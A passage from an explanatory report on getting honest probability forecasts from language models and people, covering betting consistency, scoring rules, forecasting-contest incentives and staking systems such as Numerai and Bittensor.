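| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4% | 6.3% | −0.1% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4% | −3.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6% | 11.1% | 5.0% | about 30% | 15.2% |

(A negative figure means that knowing the decision made the predictions slightly worse.)

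Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. That is a fair description of the averages, but not of the heart disease results, where the decisions of DeepSeek R1 and the minimal version of GPT-5 added about as much information as those in the example above. In that example, the diagnosed patients were three and a half times as likely to be ill as the others.

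Some of this may be noise. When the researchers repeated a question, a model's answers typically varied by about 10 percentage points. A decision in a new conversation is therefore a second noisy reading of the same evidence, and combining two such readings gives a better estimate than using one, even if neither is biased.

Poor calibration can't explain the failures. If a model gives a group of patients a 30% chance of illness when it should give 20%, correcting the number leaves the same patients grouped together, and the model's decisions still separate the ill from the healthy within that group. The researchers tried such a correction, and it didn't help.

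The models did better on the second test. Nine of the 16 combinations showed a clear, steady rise, and only Llama on the fever task clearly broke the pattern. The other six were inconclusive, including all four on diabetes.

### Naming the scoring rule

In another version of the prompt, the researchers told the models that each probability would be scored by its squared difference from the outcome. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, this changed the answers no more than asking the original question again. With high reasoning, GPT-5's answers differed by 8.9 points between repeats and 7.0 points between the two prompts. The new prompt had a larger effect on Llama, whose answers differed by 9.7 points between repeats and 21.8 points between prompts.

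This result is limited evidence about incentives. Squared error is a proper score, so a model that already reports its belief has no reason to change its answer, but a model that ignores the scoring rule won't change its answer either. Wang and colleagues' finding that stated confidence barely moves with the penalty for an error is ambiguous in the same way. The payoff may have made Llama's reports more honest, or the extra sentence may have changed how it handled the question.

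A rule that rewards exaggeration would be more informative. One such rule penalizes the absolute difference between the report and the outcome, which is the meteorologist's linear score turned into a loss. A model that believes 70% and wants to minimize its expected penalty should report 100%. Yamin and colleagues wrote a prompt with this rule but report no results for it.

### Betting against a stated belief

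*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested betting directly, rather than through medical decisions with no stated payoff. The researchers took 366 open questions from Metaculus and asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how likely each event was. In one version the model stated a number. In another it answered only "T" or "F", and the researchers used the probability it assigned to each letter. They then gave the model $100 and a market price based on Metaculus forecasts, and required it to bet on Yes or No.

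The side a model should bet on depends on the price as well as its belief. If a model puts the probability of an event at 60% and Yes costs 70 cents, it should bet on No, which costs 30 cents and by that estimate pays 40 cents on average.

Each model chose the side favoured by its stated belief at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time. When the prompt asked for the bet that maximised the expected logarithm of wealth (the Kelly bet), most models' bets were further from the ideal bet for their stated belief than a bet of zero would have been.

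Only the betting prompt showed the price, so the models may have revised their estimates when they saw it. But moving towards the price wouldn't make a model switch sides. If its stated probability is 60% and it lowers its estimate to 50% after seeing a price of 45 cents, it should still buy Yes, because switching to No would require an estimate below 45%.

The models may instead have bet on whatever they expected to happen and ignored the price. The researchers checked whether the models could bet sensibly on a fair coin at uneven odds, and all except Gemma 2 9B chose the right side every time. But neither side of a fair coin is more likely, so this check couldn't detect a model that always bets on the more likely outcome. The published example prompt also contains only one worked bet, on Yes, which some models may have copied.

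Each model bet on the same side about 85% to 90% of the time under two prompts, one asking it to maximise expected money and the other expected log wealth, so the choices weren't random. This consistency could come from a simple habit, such as backing the likelier outcome, or from a stable belief that differs from the stated one. Showing the price in both prompts and asking for the probability again after the bet would help to separate these explanations.

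### Defending confident answers

Pal and colleagues also challenged the models' answers to coding, trivia, science and maths questions with remarks such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect". A consistent model should defend an answer more often when it is more confident in it. To test this, the researchers sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and measured how closely that ranking matched a ranking of the groups by how often the model defended its answers, on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed) to +1 (identical).

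Averaged over the four datasets, GPT-4o mini scored 0.88, GPT-4o 0.84, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44 and Llama 3.1 8B 0.04. Llama scored −0.89 on the trivia questions, so it generally gave up its more confident answers more readily. The score ignores the size of the differences, so a model that defended 50% of its least confident answers and 55% of its most confident ones could still score +1. Still, the two GPT models did well on this test and badly at betting, so a model may use its confidence in one kind of action but not in another.

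The researchers also tested whether more accurate or better calibrated models were more consistent. For betting, the correlation between consistency and accuracy ranged from 0.11 to 0.64, depending on how they measured belief and what the model had to maximise. The correlation with calibration ranged from −0.46 to 0.25. They conclude that accuracy and calibration are weak guides to whether a model acts on its beliefs. But with only seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so a moderate relationship is still possible. All seven models are now old, and Smolin and Wilder found far fewer contradictions in the most capable models they tested.

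A good calibration score doesn't guarantee that a model will bet sensibly, so developers need to test its bets separately.

### Paying people to report their beliefs

Economists have the same difficulty with people, and risk aversion is one of the main reasons. Suppose a woman believes that an event is 80% likely, and a researcher pays her $8 minus $8 times her Brier loss. If she cares only about her average payment, she should report 80%. But if she values money in proportion to its square root, so that each extra dollar matters less than the last, her best report is about 74%. Compared with reporting 80%, this costs her a little if the event happens and earns her more if it doesn't. Her report understates her belief even though she understands the rule and isn't trying to deceive anyone. Risk aversion can also lead a person to bet little, which an observer could mistake for doubt.

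The binarized scoring rule is meant to keep risk aversion from changing what people report. It turns the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, and because a person can only win or not win, risk aversion gives her no reason to change her report. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people report truthfully under this rule.

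They told students the chance that a computer had picked a red urn over a blue one and asked them to report that chance. The researchers therefore knew what an honest answer would be. The prize was $8. For a student who knew that red had an 80% chance, the payoffs were:

| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
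| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |

Every student heard that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning. One group also saw how the rule worked and what each possible report would pay, as in the two middle columns. In that group, 41.5% of reports were false, compared with 21.7% in a group that didn't see these details. When the true chance wasn't 50%, 28% of reports were shifted towards 50% in the group that saw the details, compared with 6% in the group that didn't.

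This may be because, as the table shows, reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers the overall chance of winning by only one percentage point but raises the chance of winning in the unlucky case from 36% to 51%. Some students seem to have liked that insurance. Others may have had trouble combining the two chances, since a third group, given a calculator for this, made false reports 32.5% of the time. The students' separately measured attitudes to risk didn't predict who misreported.

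So explaining a truth-inducing payoff can make reports less truthful. Both groups had the same payoffs and the same assurance that honesty was best, so the harm came from the detailed numbers. Showing those numbers can also change a study's conclusions. When Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, men were more overconfident than women if the payoff details were hidden, but this gap disappeared if they were shown. A later review by the same economists, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods of eliciting beliefs discourage honest reports.

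### From people to models

The urn experiment would be easy to run on a model. A researcher could state that red has an 80% chance, ask for a report, and show the payoff table in only half the conversations. Because the correct belief is in the prompt, she wouldn't have to infer it from behaviour. Moon did something similar for abstention when he gave models the probability that an answer was correct.

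Models may not respond as the students did. In theory, the binarized rule works for anyone who wants to win the prize. A student presumably wants the $8, but nobody knows whether a model wants anything comparable. A model might still shade its reports towards 50% because it has learned from text by cautious people, but that is a guess until someone tests it. Economists can also measure a student's attitude to risk with a few extra choices and use it to interpret her bets. A model's choices might instead reflect the wording of the prompt or the role it assigns, so they might not help interpret its next bet.

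Researchers can ask a model for its probability and its bet in separate conversations, so that it can't choose the bet to match the probability it just stated, as a person might. They can also repeat each question many times, which helps them distinguish a real disagreement between the two answers from noise.

A more basic problem is that the model may not have an exact belief. The blog post *Eliciting beliefs is a difficult task* (2022) notes that people's inner picture of the world may not closely match a precise set of probabilities. The same could be true of a model whose answers vary by 10 points when a researcher repeats the question. If it says 70% and then makes a bet that implies 62%, both numbers may come from the same vague estimate. Todasco's stakes could likewise have separated safer predictions from riskier ones without any exact probabilities behind them. A payoff may then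 lead the model to settle on a number that it didn't have before. We can still test whether that number is useful by comparing how well it predicts outcomes with how well the model's answer without a payoff does.

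## Do leaderboards and prizes reward bold forecasts over honest ones?

Most forecasting contests give each entrant a proper score and award the prize to whoever has the best one. To win, a forecaster only has to score better than everyone else, and often her best chance of doing that is to report something she doesn't believe.

### A contest between two forecasters

Suppose two forecasters both believe that an event has a 70% chance, and only the one with the better Brier score wins a prize. If both report 70%, they tie and each has an even chance of winning. If one reports 71% instead, she is closer to the outcome whenever the event happens, so she wins 70% of the time. Her rival can then overtake her by reporting 72%, and so on until both report 100%. They stop there because anyone who lowers her forecast wins only if the event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time. Each forecaster's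 expected Brier loss has risen from 0.21 to 0.30, and each still has only an even chance of winning.

The same thing can happen when the forecasters disagree. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of one forecaster who thinks an event is 80% likely and another who thinks it is 90% likely. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. Reporting 95% instead would make her the winner if it does happen, which in her view raises her chance of winning to 80%.

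Even a forecaster who knows nothing about an event can win more often by sounding certain. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) analyses a one-question contest between a forecaster who knows the event's true chance and one who has no information. If the true chance is 70%, the informed forecaster's best report is 100%. The uninformed forecaster would then win 30% of the time by honestly reporting 50%, but 40% of the time by tossing a coin to choose between reporting 0% and 100%.

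Real forecasters usually care about both their score and their rank. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) modelled this for two forecasters and one event, using a payoff that combines a proper score with a bonus for coming first. As Witkowski and colleagues summarise the result, forecasters who care about rank typically want to report probabilities more extreme than the ones they believe.

Exaggeration can sometimes help the organiser. Witkowski and colleagues also cite a 2013 paper by Lichtendahl and others which showed that, under certain assumptions about what each forecaster knows, a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. A plausible reason is that a simple average tends to be too cautious when each forecaster has only part of the evidence. But an organiser with honest forecasts can correct that caution with a better formula, and Witkowski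 and colleagues note that such formulas consistently beat simple averaging in practice.

Some contestants openly choose their forecasts to win a prize. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a data science site, to predict the results of a college basketball tournament. He told Kaggle that he had modelled the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. The organiser therefore received forecasts designed to beat other entries, and Landgraf spent part of his effort studying his rivals instead of basketball.

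### More questions and more entrants

On a single question, a bold forecast adds very little to an entrant's expected loss. Over many questions, an entrant who reports 90% on events that have a 70% chance will lose an average of 0.25 per question, instead of the 0.21 she would lose by honestly reporting 70%. But her results also vary more. Her loss is 0.8 higher when an event doesn't happen than when it does, compared with a difference of 0.4 for the honest report.

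That extra variation is useful in a large field, where only an unusually good result wins. Suppose 100 equally skilled forecasters are all honest, and luck spreads their final Brier scores around an average of 0.200 with a standard deviation of 0.010. Each has a 1% chance of coming first, and the best of any 99 rivals will typically score about 0.175. Now suppose one forecaster becomes bolder, which worsens her expected score to 0.205 but doubles the standard deviation to 0.020. She will lose to a typical rival about 59% of the time, yet her chance of coming first rises to about 7%. (This treats the scores as normally distributed and independent. In practice everyone answers the same questions, so an entrant can gain only where her forecasts differ from the others'.)

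Monroe and colleagues show that honesty isn't always the best strategy in a long contest, and that the best forecaster can gain by being too cautious. Many organisers have assumed that long contests avoid this problem because skill eventually outweighs luck. The paper quotes the statistician David Aldous, who wrote in 2019 that "in the long run it is best to be 'honest.'"

In their example, one forecaster knows the bias of every coin in a long series, while all the others know nothing and report 50% each time. Suppose each coin has a 90% chance of landing on its favoured side. The uninformed forecasters always get a Brier score of 0.25. If the informed forecaster reports 90%, she beats them only when more than 70% of the coins land on their favoured side. If she reports 70%, she needs only more than 60%. With ten coins, reporting 70% raises her chance of winning outright from 93.0% to 98.7%,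 but worsens her expected score.

Monroe and colleagues prove that this incentive never disappears, however many coins there are, but it soon becomes very small. With 32 coins, the informed forecaster would win more than 99.9% of the time by being honest, so she would hedge only if she cared about raising her chance of winning by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Their proof concerns how far the best report is from her belief, not how much she gains by reporting it instead of her belief.

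They also find that a long contest can produce nearly honest reports when two forecasters have similar skill and each is quite uncertain how the other will do. If the race is close, each extra point adds about the same amount to a forecaster's chance of winning, however well she has done on the other questions. Maximising her chance of winning is then almost the same as maximising her expected score, which she does by reporting what she believes. Their limit on how far her reports will stray from her beliefs shrinks with the fourth root of the number of questions, so halving it takes 16 times as many questions.

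Those conditions are hard to maintain for long, because asking more questions also reveals who is better. Once one forecaster is clearly ahead, she has a reason to hedge and her rival to gamble. With more than two contestants, even the best forecaster must beat whichever of the others is luckiest, and Monroe and colleagues expect skilled forecasters to exaggerate. They suggest that organisers show less of the leaderboard during a contest, because a contestant who doesn't know her position has less reason to adjust her forecasts to it. They also conjecture that one of the best forecasters will usually still win a long contest. If so, a ranking could be a reasonable way to choose whom to hire, even if it is a poor way to collect probabilities.

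### A lottery that keeps forecasters honest

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule can always give entrants a strict incentive to be honest. For any set of outcomes and rival reports, an entrant either wins the prize or doesn't. She can report infinitely many probabilities, but there are only a few possible results, so many different reports must be equally good for her.

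Their solution is to let better forecasts buy a better chance in a lottery. Everyone submits a probability, and the organiser waits for the outcome and gives each entrant a score of 1 minus her Brier loss. Each of the n entrants starts with an equal chance of the prize, which the organiser then adjusts:

chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

These chances always add up to 1, and the organiser draws the winner accordingly. With three entrants, the results might look like this:

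| Report | Score if the event happens | Chance of the prize | Score if it doesn't happen | Chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | 40.5% | 0.19 | 17.2% |
| 70% | 0.91 | 36.5% | 0.51 | 33.2% |
| 40% | 0.64 | 23.0% | 0.84 | 49.7% |

An entrant's report affects only her own score in this formula, so the report with the best expected score also gives her the best chance of the prize. In the contest between two forecasters who both believe 70%, moving to 100% now lowers a forecaster's chance of winning from 50% to 45.5%. As with the binarized scoring rule, her attitude to risk doesn't matter.

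The subtraction is needed to keep entrants honest. If the organiser instead divided each score by the total of all scores, the chances would still add up to 1, but the total would depend on the outcome, so entrants would gain by shifting their reports towards the less likely result.

Keeping forecasters honest in this way means that the best one often loses. In the table, the person who said 40% still has a 23% chance of the prize when the event happens. Nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, so in a contest with 100 entrants even a perfect forecaster would win at most 2% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, for one event and two forecasters and under mild conditions, no other contest that rewards honest forecasts picks the better forecaster more often.

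A contest with many events can pick the most accurate forecaster more reliably by holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 100%, but slowly. Suppose one of two forecasters has a Brier score that is better by 0.02 on average. She wins each lottery 51% of the time, so she would need roughly 4,100 events to have a 90% chance of winning the contest. If both forecasters were honest anyway, and their forecasts typically differed by 15 percentage points on events with probabilities near 50%, comparing total scores would give her the same 90% chance with about 90 events.

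This version also requires that knowing about one event doesn't help forecasters predict the others. A set of questions about one national election would break that condition, since the same polling error could affect all of them. The single lottery works even for related events, but its limit of 2/n still applies.

### What happened on human forecasting sites

Bold probabilities are only one of several problems on sites where people forecast for points and prizes. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) examined Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell as they worked at the time. Metaculus tournaments paid the top few places, which encouraged forecasters to distort their probabilities to win one of them. Good Judgment Open's rule for turning daily forecasts into a score wasn't proper, so a forecaster with correct beliefs could sometimes score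 better by entering a probability much higher than they believed.

Averaging scores also rewards forecasters for choosing easy questions. If an event has a 50% chance, even a perfect forecaster expects a Brier loss of 0.25. A forecaster whose average loss is 0.16 can therefore expect to worsen it by answering any question with a true chance between 20% and 80%, even if she knows that chance exactly. To protect her average, she should skip these questions, which are often the ones a client most needs help with.

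Adding up scores relative to other people's has the opposite effect and rewards people for answering every question. Suppose two forecasters report 20% and 60%, and a third copies their average of 40%. If the event happens, the first two lose 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40, while the copier loses 0.36. If it doesn't happen, they lose an average of 0.20 and the copier loses 0.16. The copier beats their average by 0.04 either way, without knowing anything about the question. One of the two researchers, himself a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus, believed someone could reach its top 100 within a few months by copying the community forecast without any thought.

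Competition also made people keep information to themselves. When the first round of a Metaculus tournament on AI progress attracted few forecasts, the organisers required participants to post at least three comments to take part in later rounds. But participants knew that sharing insights would reduce their expected share of the $50,000 prize, and one top-ten forecaster said he had come to comment less for this reason.

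Timing can distort forecasts too. One CSET-Foretell question asked whether the US government would file an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. A forecaster in the site's top 1% commented that he would get a lot of points if it resolved "yes", and that it could resolve "no" only after several years, when he probably wouldn't care about his score any more.

Sempere and Lawsen also describe a forecaster who opens many fake accounts and makes bad forecasts with them so that her real account looks better by comparison. A person has to run those accounts by hand, but a developer can easily run 50 copies of a bot. The developer could also give each copy a different set of bold forecasts and publicise only the copy that ranked first.

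### Copying the market price

AI forecasters have the same incentive to copy when a question has a public market price. A short program that repeated Polymarket's prices would easily have beaten the forecaster that Turtel and colleagues trained. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) cites figures from ForecastBench, a benchmark with regularly updated questions. On market questions, the Brier score of leading 2024 models improved from 0.136 to 0.122 when they saw the crowd's forecast. Expert human forecasters scored 0.096.

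Copying a market price isn't dishonest. If an agent has no better information, the price may well be its best estimate, and a proper score rewards it for reporting that estimate. But the user learns nothing she couldn't have read on Polymarket for free.

Foresight Arena, a contest for AI agents on Polymarket questions, deals with this by subtracting the agent's Brier score from the market's. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov call the difference the Alpha Score. If the price is 60 cents, an agent forecasts 80% and the event happens, the market's Brier score is 0.16 and the agent's is 0.04, so the agent's Alpha Score is 0.12. If the event doesn't happen, its Alpha Score is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28. An agent that copies the price always gets zero. The Alpha Score is still proper because the agent's forecast can't change the market's Brier score.

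Agents can't copy each other's forecasts either. Each agent first submits a scrambled version of its forecasts, which others can't read and it can't change later. After the deadline, it reveals the originals, and a program on a public blockchain checks that they match the scrambled version. The contest uses the market price at the same deadline.

The Alpha Score shows whether an agent has added anything to the price, but it doesn't fix the incentives of a leaderboard. When all the agents answer the same questions, the score subtracts each agent's loss from the same number, so the ranking is the same as under the Brier score. An agent trying to come first therefore has the same reason to exaggerate.

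It also takes many forecasts to distinguish skill from luck. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that an agent whose true edge over the market is 0.02 needs about 350 forecasts to have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant edge. With an edge of 0.01, it needs about 1,400. They assume the agent's forecasts differ from the market price by 15 points and the events have close to even odds.

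Under the same assumptions, suppose the price always equals the true probability, and an ignorant but bold agent moves 15 points away from it in a random direction on every question. On average it scores −0.0225. After 35 forecasts, or five rounds of seven questions, it has a 19% chance of a positive score and about a 5% chance of a score above 0.02. If 20 such agents entered, we would expect about one to score above 0.02 and look like a skilled forecaster. A leaderboard based on so few forecasts can therefore reward boldness that lowers an agent's expected score. After 350 forecasts, each agent would have only about a 0.3% chance of a positive score.

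The contest does little to prevent an operator from entering 20 agents. Anyone can register, and the organisers pay the transaction fees. They limit each agent to one set of forecasts per round, but that doesn't limit how many agents a person can own. (Some contests require a deposit that bad forecasts can lose, which at least makes extra entries expensive.)

The paper's own leaderboard ranks simulated agents. Three had information about the true probabilities and finished slightly above the market, with average Alpha Scores between 0.003 and 0.005, but none of those results was statistically significant after 350 forecasts. Two others copied the market price with random errors and finished below zero. An exact copy of the price would have come fourth out of seven. In May 2026, live results were still accumulating.

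In a contest like this, the ranking mainly affects the people who enter the agents. A model asked for a probability may have no information that it is being ranked, but its operator knows and can push its forecasts towards 0% and 100% with a line of code. To see how rank affects the model itself, someone has to tell the model its rank.

### Alpha Arena

The company Nof1 did this in Alpha Arena, a contest in which language models trade with real money. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the first season, in which six models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency contracts with the single goal of maximising profit. The next season, 1.5, opened on November 19, 2025, according to Struct, which listed a betting market on the winner. The podcast Limitless said a total of $320,000 was at stake, which would give each of eight models four accounts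 of $10,000.

Each model traded US shares in four modes. *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a student project that uses the contest, describes a baseline mode, a "Monk" mode that stressed preserving capital, and a "Situational Awareness" mode that showed the model its current rank and gave it the goal of ranking first. The fourth mode was called "Max Leverage".

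Partway through the season, the website AIgazine reported that xAI's Grok 4.20 was leading in the Situational Awareness mode with a return of 34.59%, up from about 12% ten days earlier. AIgazine later reported that Grok accounts were in first, fourth, fifth and seventh place. These results don't establish that seeing its rank made Grok trade better, or even more boldly.

The results don't support either conclusion. Grok did well in all four modes, so the model or luck seems to have mattered more than the mode. Even if the modes made no difference, the account that saw the rankings would have had a one-in-four chance of being the best of Grok's four. The Situational Awareness prompt also changed the model's goal in addition to showing its rank, and a model told to become number one might gamble more even if it never saw a leaderboard.

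Large returns over a few days are also weak evidence when accounts use borrowed money. In the first season, Claude Sonnet 4.5's total return rose from 2.6% to 23.0% in under 16 hours. By then its account, worth about $12,300, held positions worth about $91,000, so a 1% fall in the prices of those coins would have reduced the account's value by more than 7%. Nof1 warned that the first season was short, had a small sample and might reflect biases in the prompt. It had also found that the models were highly sensitive to seemingly trivial changes in the prompt, so it is even harder to attribute a difference between two modes to the rank.

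A better experiment would run many accounts per model in each mode over the same period, with the same goal. It would also show some accounts a false rank chosen at random. A model's true rank depends on its earlier trades, so accounts that take more risks in last place may be there because they were already taking risks.

### Models that know they are behind

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to their position in a game about companies racing to develop AI. In each round, every player chooses a safe move that advances it by 1 or an unsafe move that advances it by 1.5 and pays more immediately. The game ends after an unknown number of rounds. The player furthest ahead wins a large prize, but the more often it has chosen the unsafe move, the more likely it is to lose everything.

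In races between three, four or five players, the researchers compared how often two small OpenAI models chose the unsafe move in different positions. They also varied the instructions, from describing the player as very cautious to describing it as keen on risk:

| Model and instructions | In the lead | In the middle | In last place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no personality | 19.7% | 30.4% | 33.1% |
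| GPT-5-nano, cautious | 5.9% | 14.6% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5-nano, moderate | 40.7% | 38.1% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5-nano, risk-seeking | 63.2% | 54.3% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no personality | 83.6% | 84.8% | 86.5% |

With no personality in the prompt, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, as people did in an earlier two-player version of the game. But a risk-seeking personality reversed this pattern, and GPT-5.4-nano behaved almost the same in every position. Changing the personality had a much larger effect than changing the position.

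Even the first row is weak evidence that being behind makes a model bolder. The researchers didn't assign positions at random, and they counted players tied for first as leaders. Everyone is tied at the start, and players who all keep choosing the safe move stay tied. Those safe moves count as moves by leaders, which lowers the leaders' rate even if position has no effect on the model's choices.

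The payoffs also give a player in last place a good reason to choose the unsafe move. Only the winner can lose everything, so a player with no hope of winning earns more from that move and faces no danger. GPT-5-nano may have inferred this from the payoffs, or its choices may reflect the idea in its training text that people who are behind should gamble. In the poker experiments by Rong and colleagues, most models instead played more cautiously when they were short of chips.

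Models don't report a probability in either game, so we don't know whether a model would exaggerate a forecast to climb a leaderboard. A researcher could test this fairly simply by asking a model about the same event in many conversations, each time telling it its rivals' forecasts and that only first place wins a prize. In each conversation, she would also tell it, at random, that it was either far ahead or far behind. A model that was trying to win the prize would move towards its rivals' forecasts when ahead and away from them when behind. If it became bolder in both cases, it would probably be reacting to the mention of a contest rather than to its position.

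## Does staking money discipline the model or its owner?

Entering 20 bots that make bold forecasts in a contest costs very little if entry is free. Some systems that buy machine forecasts make this expensive by requiring a stake, which is money or digital tokens that the owner locks up behind a model's predictions. The owner gets the stake back with a reward if the predictions score well, and loses some or all of it if they score badly. Blockchain projects call this penalty slashing, or burning if they destroy the tokens.

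### When a stake is worth placing

Suppose the owner gains G tokens if her model scores well and loses L tokens if it scores badly. If she thinks it has a probability p of scoring well, staking is worthwhile when

pG > (1 − p)L, which means p > L/(G + L).

With a reward of 20 tokens and a loss of 30, she should stake only if p is above 60%. At 70% she expects to gain 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30 = 5 tokens, and at 50% she expects to lose 5. A model deciding whether to answer a question when errors are penalized faces the same calculation, but here p is the owner's belief about her model. The model might give a candidate a 55% chance of winning an election while its owner is 90% sure that the model will score well.

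A buyer can also use stakes to decide how much weight to give each forecast. If one model forecasts 0.6 with 90 tokens behind it and another forecasts 0.8 with 10 tokens, the stake-weighted average is (90 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.8)/100 = 0.62, compared with an ordinary average of 0.70. The weighted average is more accurate if the true probability is 0.6 and less accurate if it is 0.8, so stake weighting helps only if larger stakes tend to back better forecasts.

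Differences in wealth can easily break that link. Suppose the owner staking 90 tokens has 1,000, and the owner staking 10 has only 20. Under the Kelly rule at even odds, staking 9% of your wealth implies a confidence of about 55%, while staking half implies 75%. The less confident owner would still get nine times the weight.

### Numerai

Numerai is a hedge fund that trades on predictions from outside data scientists. It introduced a token called Numeraire (NMR) in 2017 because contestants kept submitting models that fitted past data well but failed on new data. *Numeraire* (Craib, Bradway and colleagues, 2017) proposed an auction to make this unprofitable. Each model's owner named the number of tokens, c, that she would risk to win one dollar. A model passed if its logarithmic score on new data was better than the score for answering 50% to every question.

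If a dollar buys e tokens, an owner who risks c tokens per dollar of prize money breaks even when her chance of winning is p = c/(c + e). With e = 2, an owner who risks 4 tokens (worth $2) per dollar needs to be at least 67% sure of winning. Craib and colleagues argue that these bids would reveal what owners thought of their models, but the auction gave owners a reason to bid low. An owner who was 90% sure would break even at 18 tokens per dollar, but by bidding 4 she would expect to make 70 cents per dollar of prize money. The auction paid the highest bids first until the money ran out, so her best bid was the lowest that would still get paid. A bid of 4 would therefore show only that she was at least 67% sure.

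Numerai has since replaced the auction with the system in Numerai's *Staking*. An owner locks up NMR behind one model for one round. In the main contest, the model's return is currently

3 × correlation score + 15 × contribution score,

limited to between −100% and +100% of the stake. The correlation score measures how well the predictions match later market results. To calculate the contribution score, as Numerai's *Meta Model Contribution* sets out, Numerai removes whatever the predictions share with its combined forecast, the Meta Model, and measures how well the rest matches the market. A model with scores of 0.02 and 0.005 earns 0.06 + 0.075 = 13.5%, so a stake of 100 NMR becomes 113.5. If the contribution score were −0.01, the same stake would lose 9 NMR, which Numerai would burn.

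Numerai doesn't require owners to stake. It scores unstaked models the same way as staked ones but gives them no weight in the Meta Model. It reasons that random or malicious submissions will sometimes score well by luck, and that people who risk their own money are probably trying to be accurate.

The formula alone gives only weak protection against noise. Random predictions should score about zero on average, so their owner would neither gain nor lose tokens in the long run. She would still be risking and tying up her money for nothing, which deters most people.

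Numerai plans to change its payouts twice in November 2026. It will first raise the maximum gain to 200% of the stake and keep the maximum loss at 100%. A reckless model that was equally likely to score +200% or −200% before these limits would then gain 50% of its stake on average, although scores that extreme may be very rare. About a week later, Numerai will start reducing the gains, but not the losses, of models whose predictions change a lot between rounds (high "churn"). A churn of 0.1 or less will carry no penalty, but a model with a churn of 0.5 would keep less than 4% of any gain. Someone who submitted new random numbers every round would then lose money on average.

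Two Numerai users discuss stake weighting in a forum thread, *Are the Meta Model weights optimal?*, though neither offers data. One asks whether it favours people who are rich or willing to take risks, and whether weights based on a year of scores would be better. The other replies that owners can change their models at any time, so a good record may belong to a model no longer in use. Scores also take a long time to accumulate, whereas an owner can change her stake as soon as she changes her model.

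In principle, stake weighting corrects itself as stakes grow on good models and shrink on bad ones, but this happens slowly. Numerai calculates that an owner who gained 10% in every round and restaked everything would increase her stake by about 47% over 260 rounds, or roughly a year. At that rate, the owner with 10 tokens would need nearly six years to reach 90, even if the richer owner's stake never grew. She could catch up faster if she had the money to buy more tokens.

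### A forecasting subnet on Bittensor

Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays people in newly created tokens, called TAO, for producing and judging AI work. It is divided into separate markets called subnets, each with its own task, which miners do and validators score the results. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (Maymin, 2026) counts 128 subnets and reports that 41% of each subnet's new tokens go to miners, 41% to validators and 18% to the subnet's owner.

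One of these subnets, Synth, buys forecasts of the prices of bitcoin, gold, several US shares and other assets. For the 24-hour forecasts, each miner submits 1,000 simulated price paths for the next day. When the day is over, validators score the paths with the continuous ranked probability score, a proper scoring rule for quantities such as prices. The score is the average distance between the simulated values and the real one, minus half the average distance between pairs of simulated values, and lower scores are better.

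Suppose a price is equally likely to rise or fall by 10 points, and a lower score is better. A miner does best by forecasting honestly, with half of her simulations at +10 and half at −10. Their average distance from the result is 10, and subtracting 5 for their spread gives her a score of 5 whether the price rises or falls. If she put them all at 0, she would score 10. If she put them all at +10, she would score 0 or 20, which also averages 10.

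Validators average each miner's results over the last ten days and convert the averages into payments. A miner whose average is L gets a share proportional to e^(−0.1L), so an average 10 points lower earns about 2.7 times as much. Validators also give the worst 10% of forecasts the score at the 90th percentile. This gives weaker miners some reason to gamble, because a disastrous forecast scores no worse than a poor one.

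Synth's formula doesn't include the miner's own stake. On Bittensor, stake mainly gives power to the validators, who score the miners. *Yuma Consensus* describes how the network combines validators' scores according to their stakes and rewards validators for agreeing with the result. Suppose three validators hold 60%, 30% and 10% of the stake and give a miner scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The network finds the highest score backed by at least half of the stake, which is 0.2, and cuts the other two scores down to it. A validator with most of the stake can therefore hold down any miner's score. On Synth, honest validators should agree anyway because they can all look up the price, so stakes matter most when a majority is dishonest or careless.

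Bittensor's penalties are also milder than Numerai's. Under its reward formulas, a miner who forecasts badly or a validator who disagrees with the majority earns fewer new tokens but doesn't lose any existing stake.

### Do Bittensor's rewards follow performance or stake?

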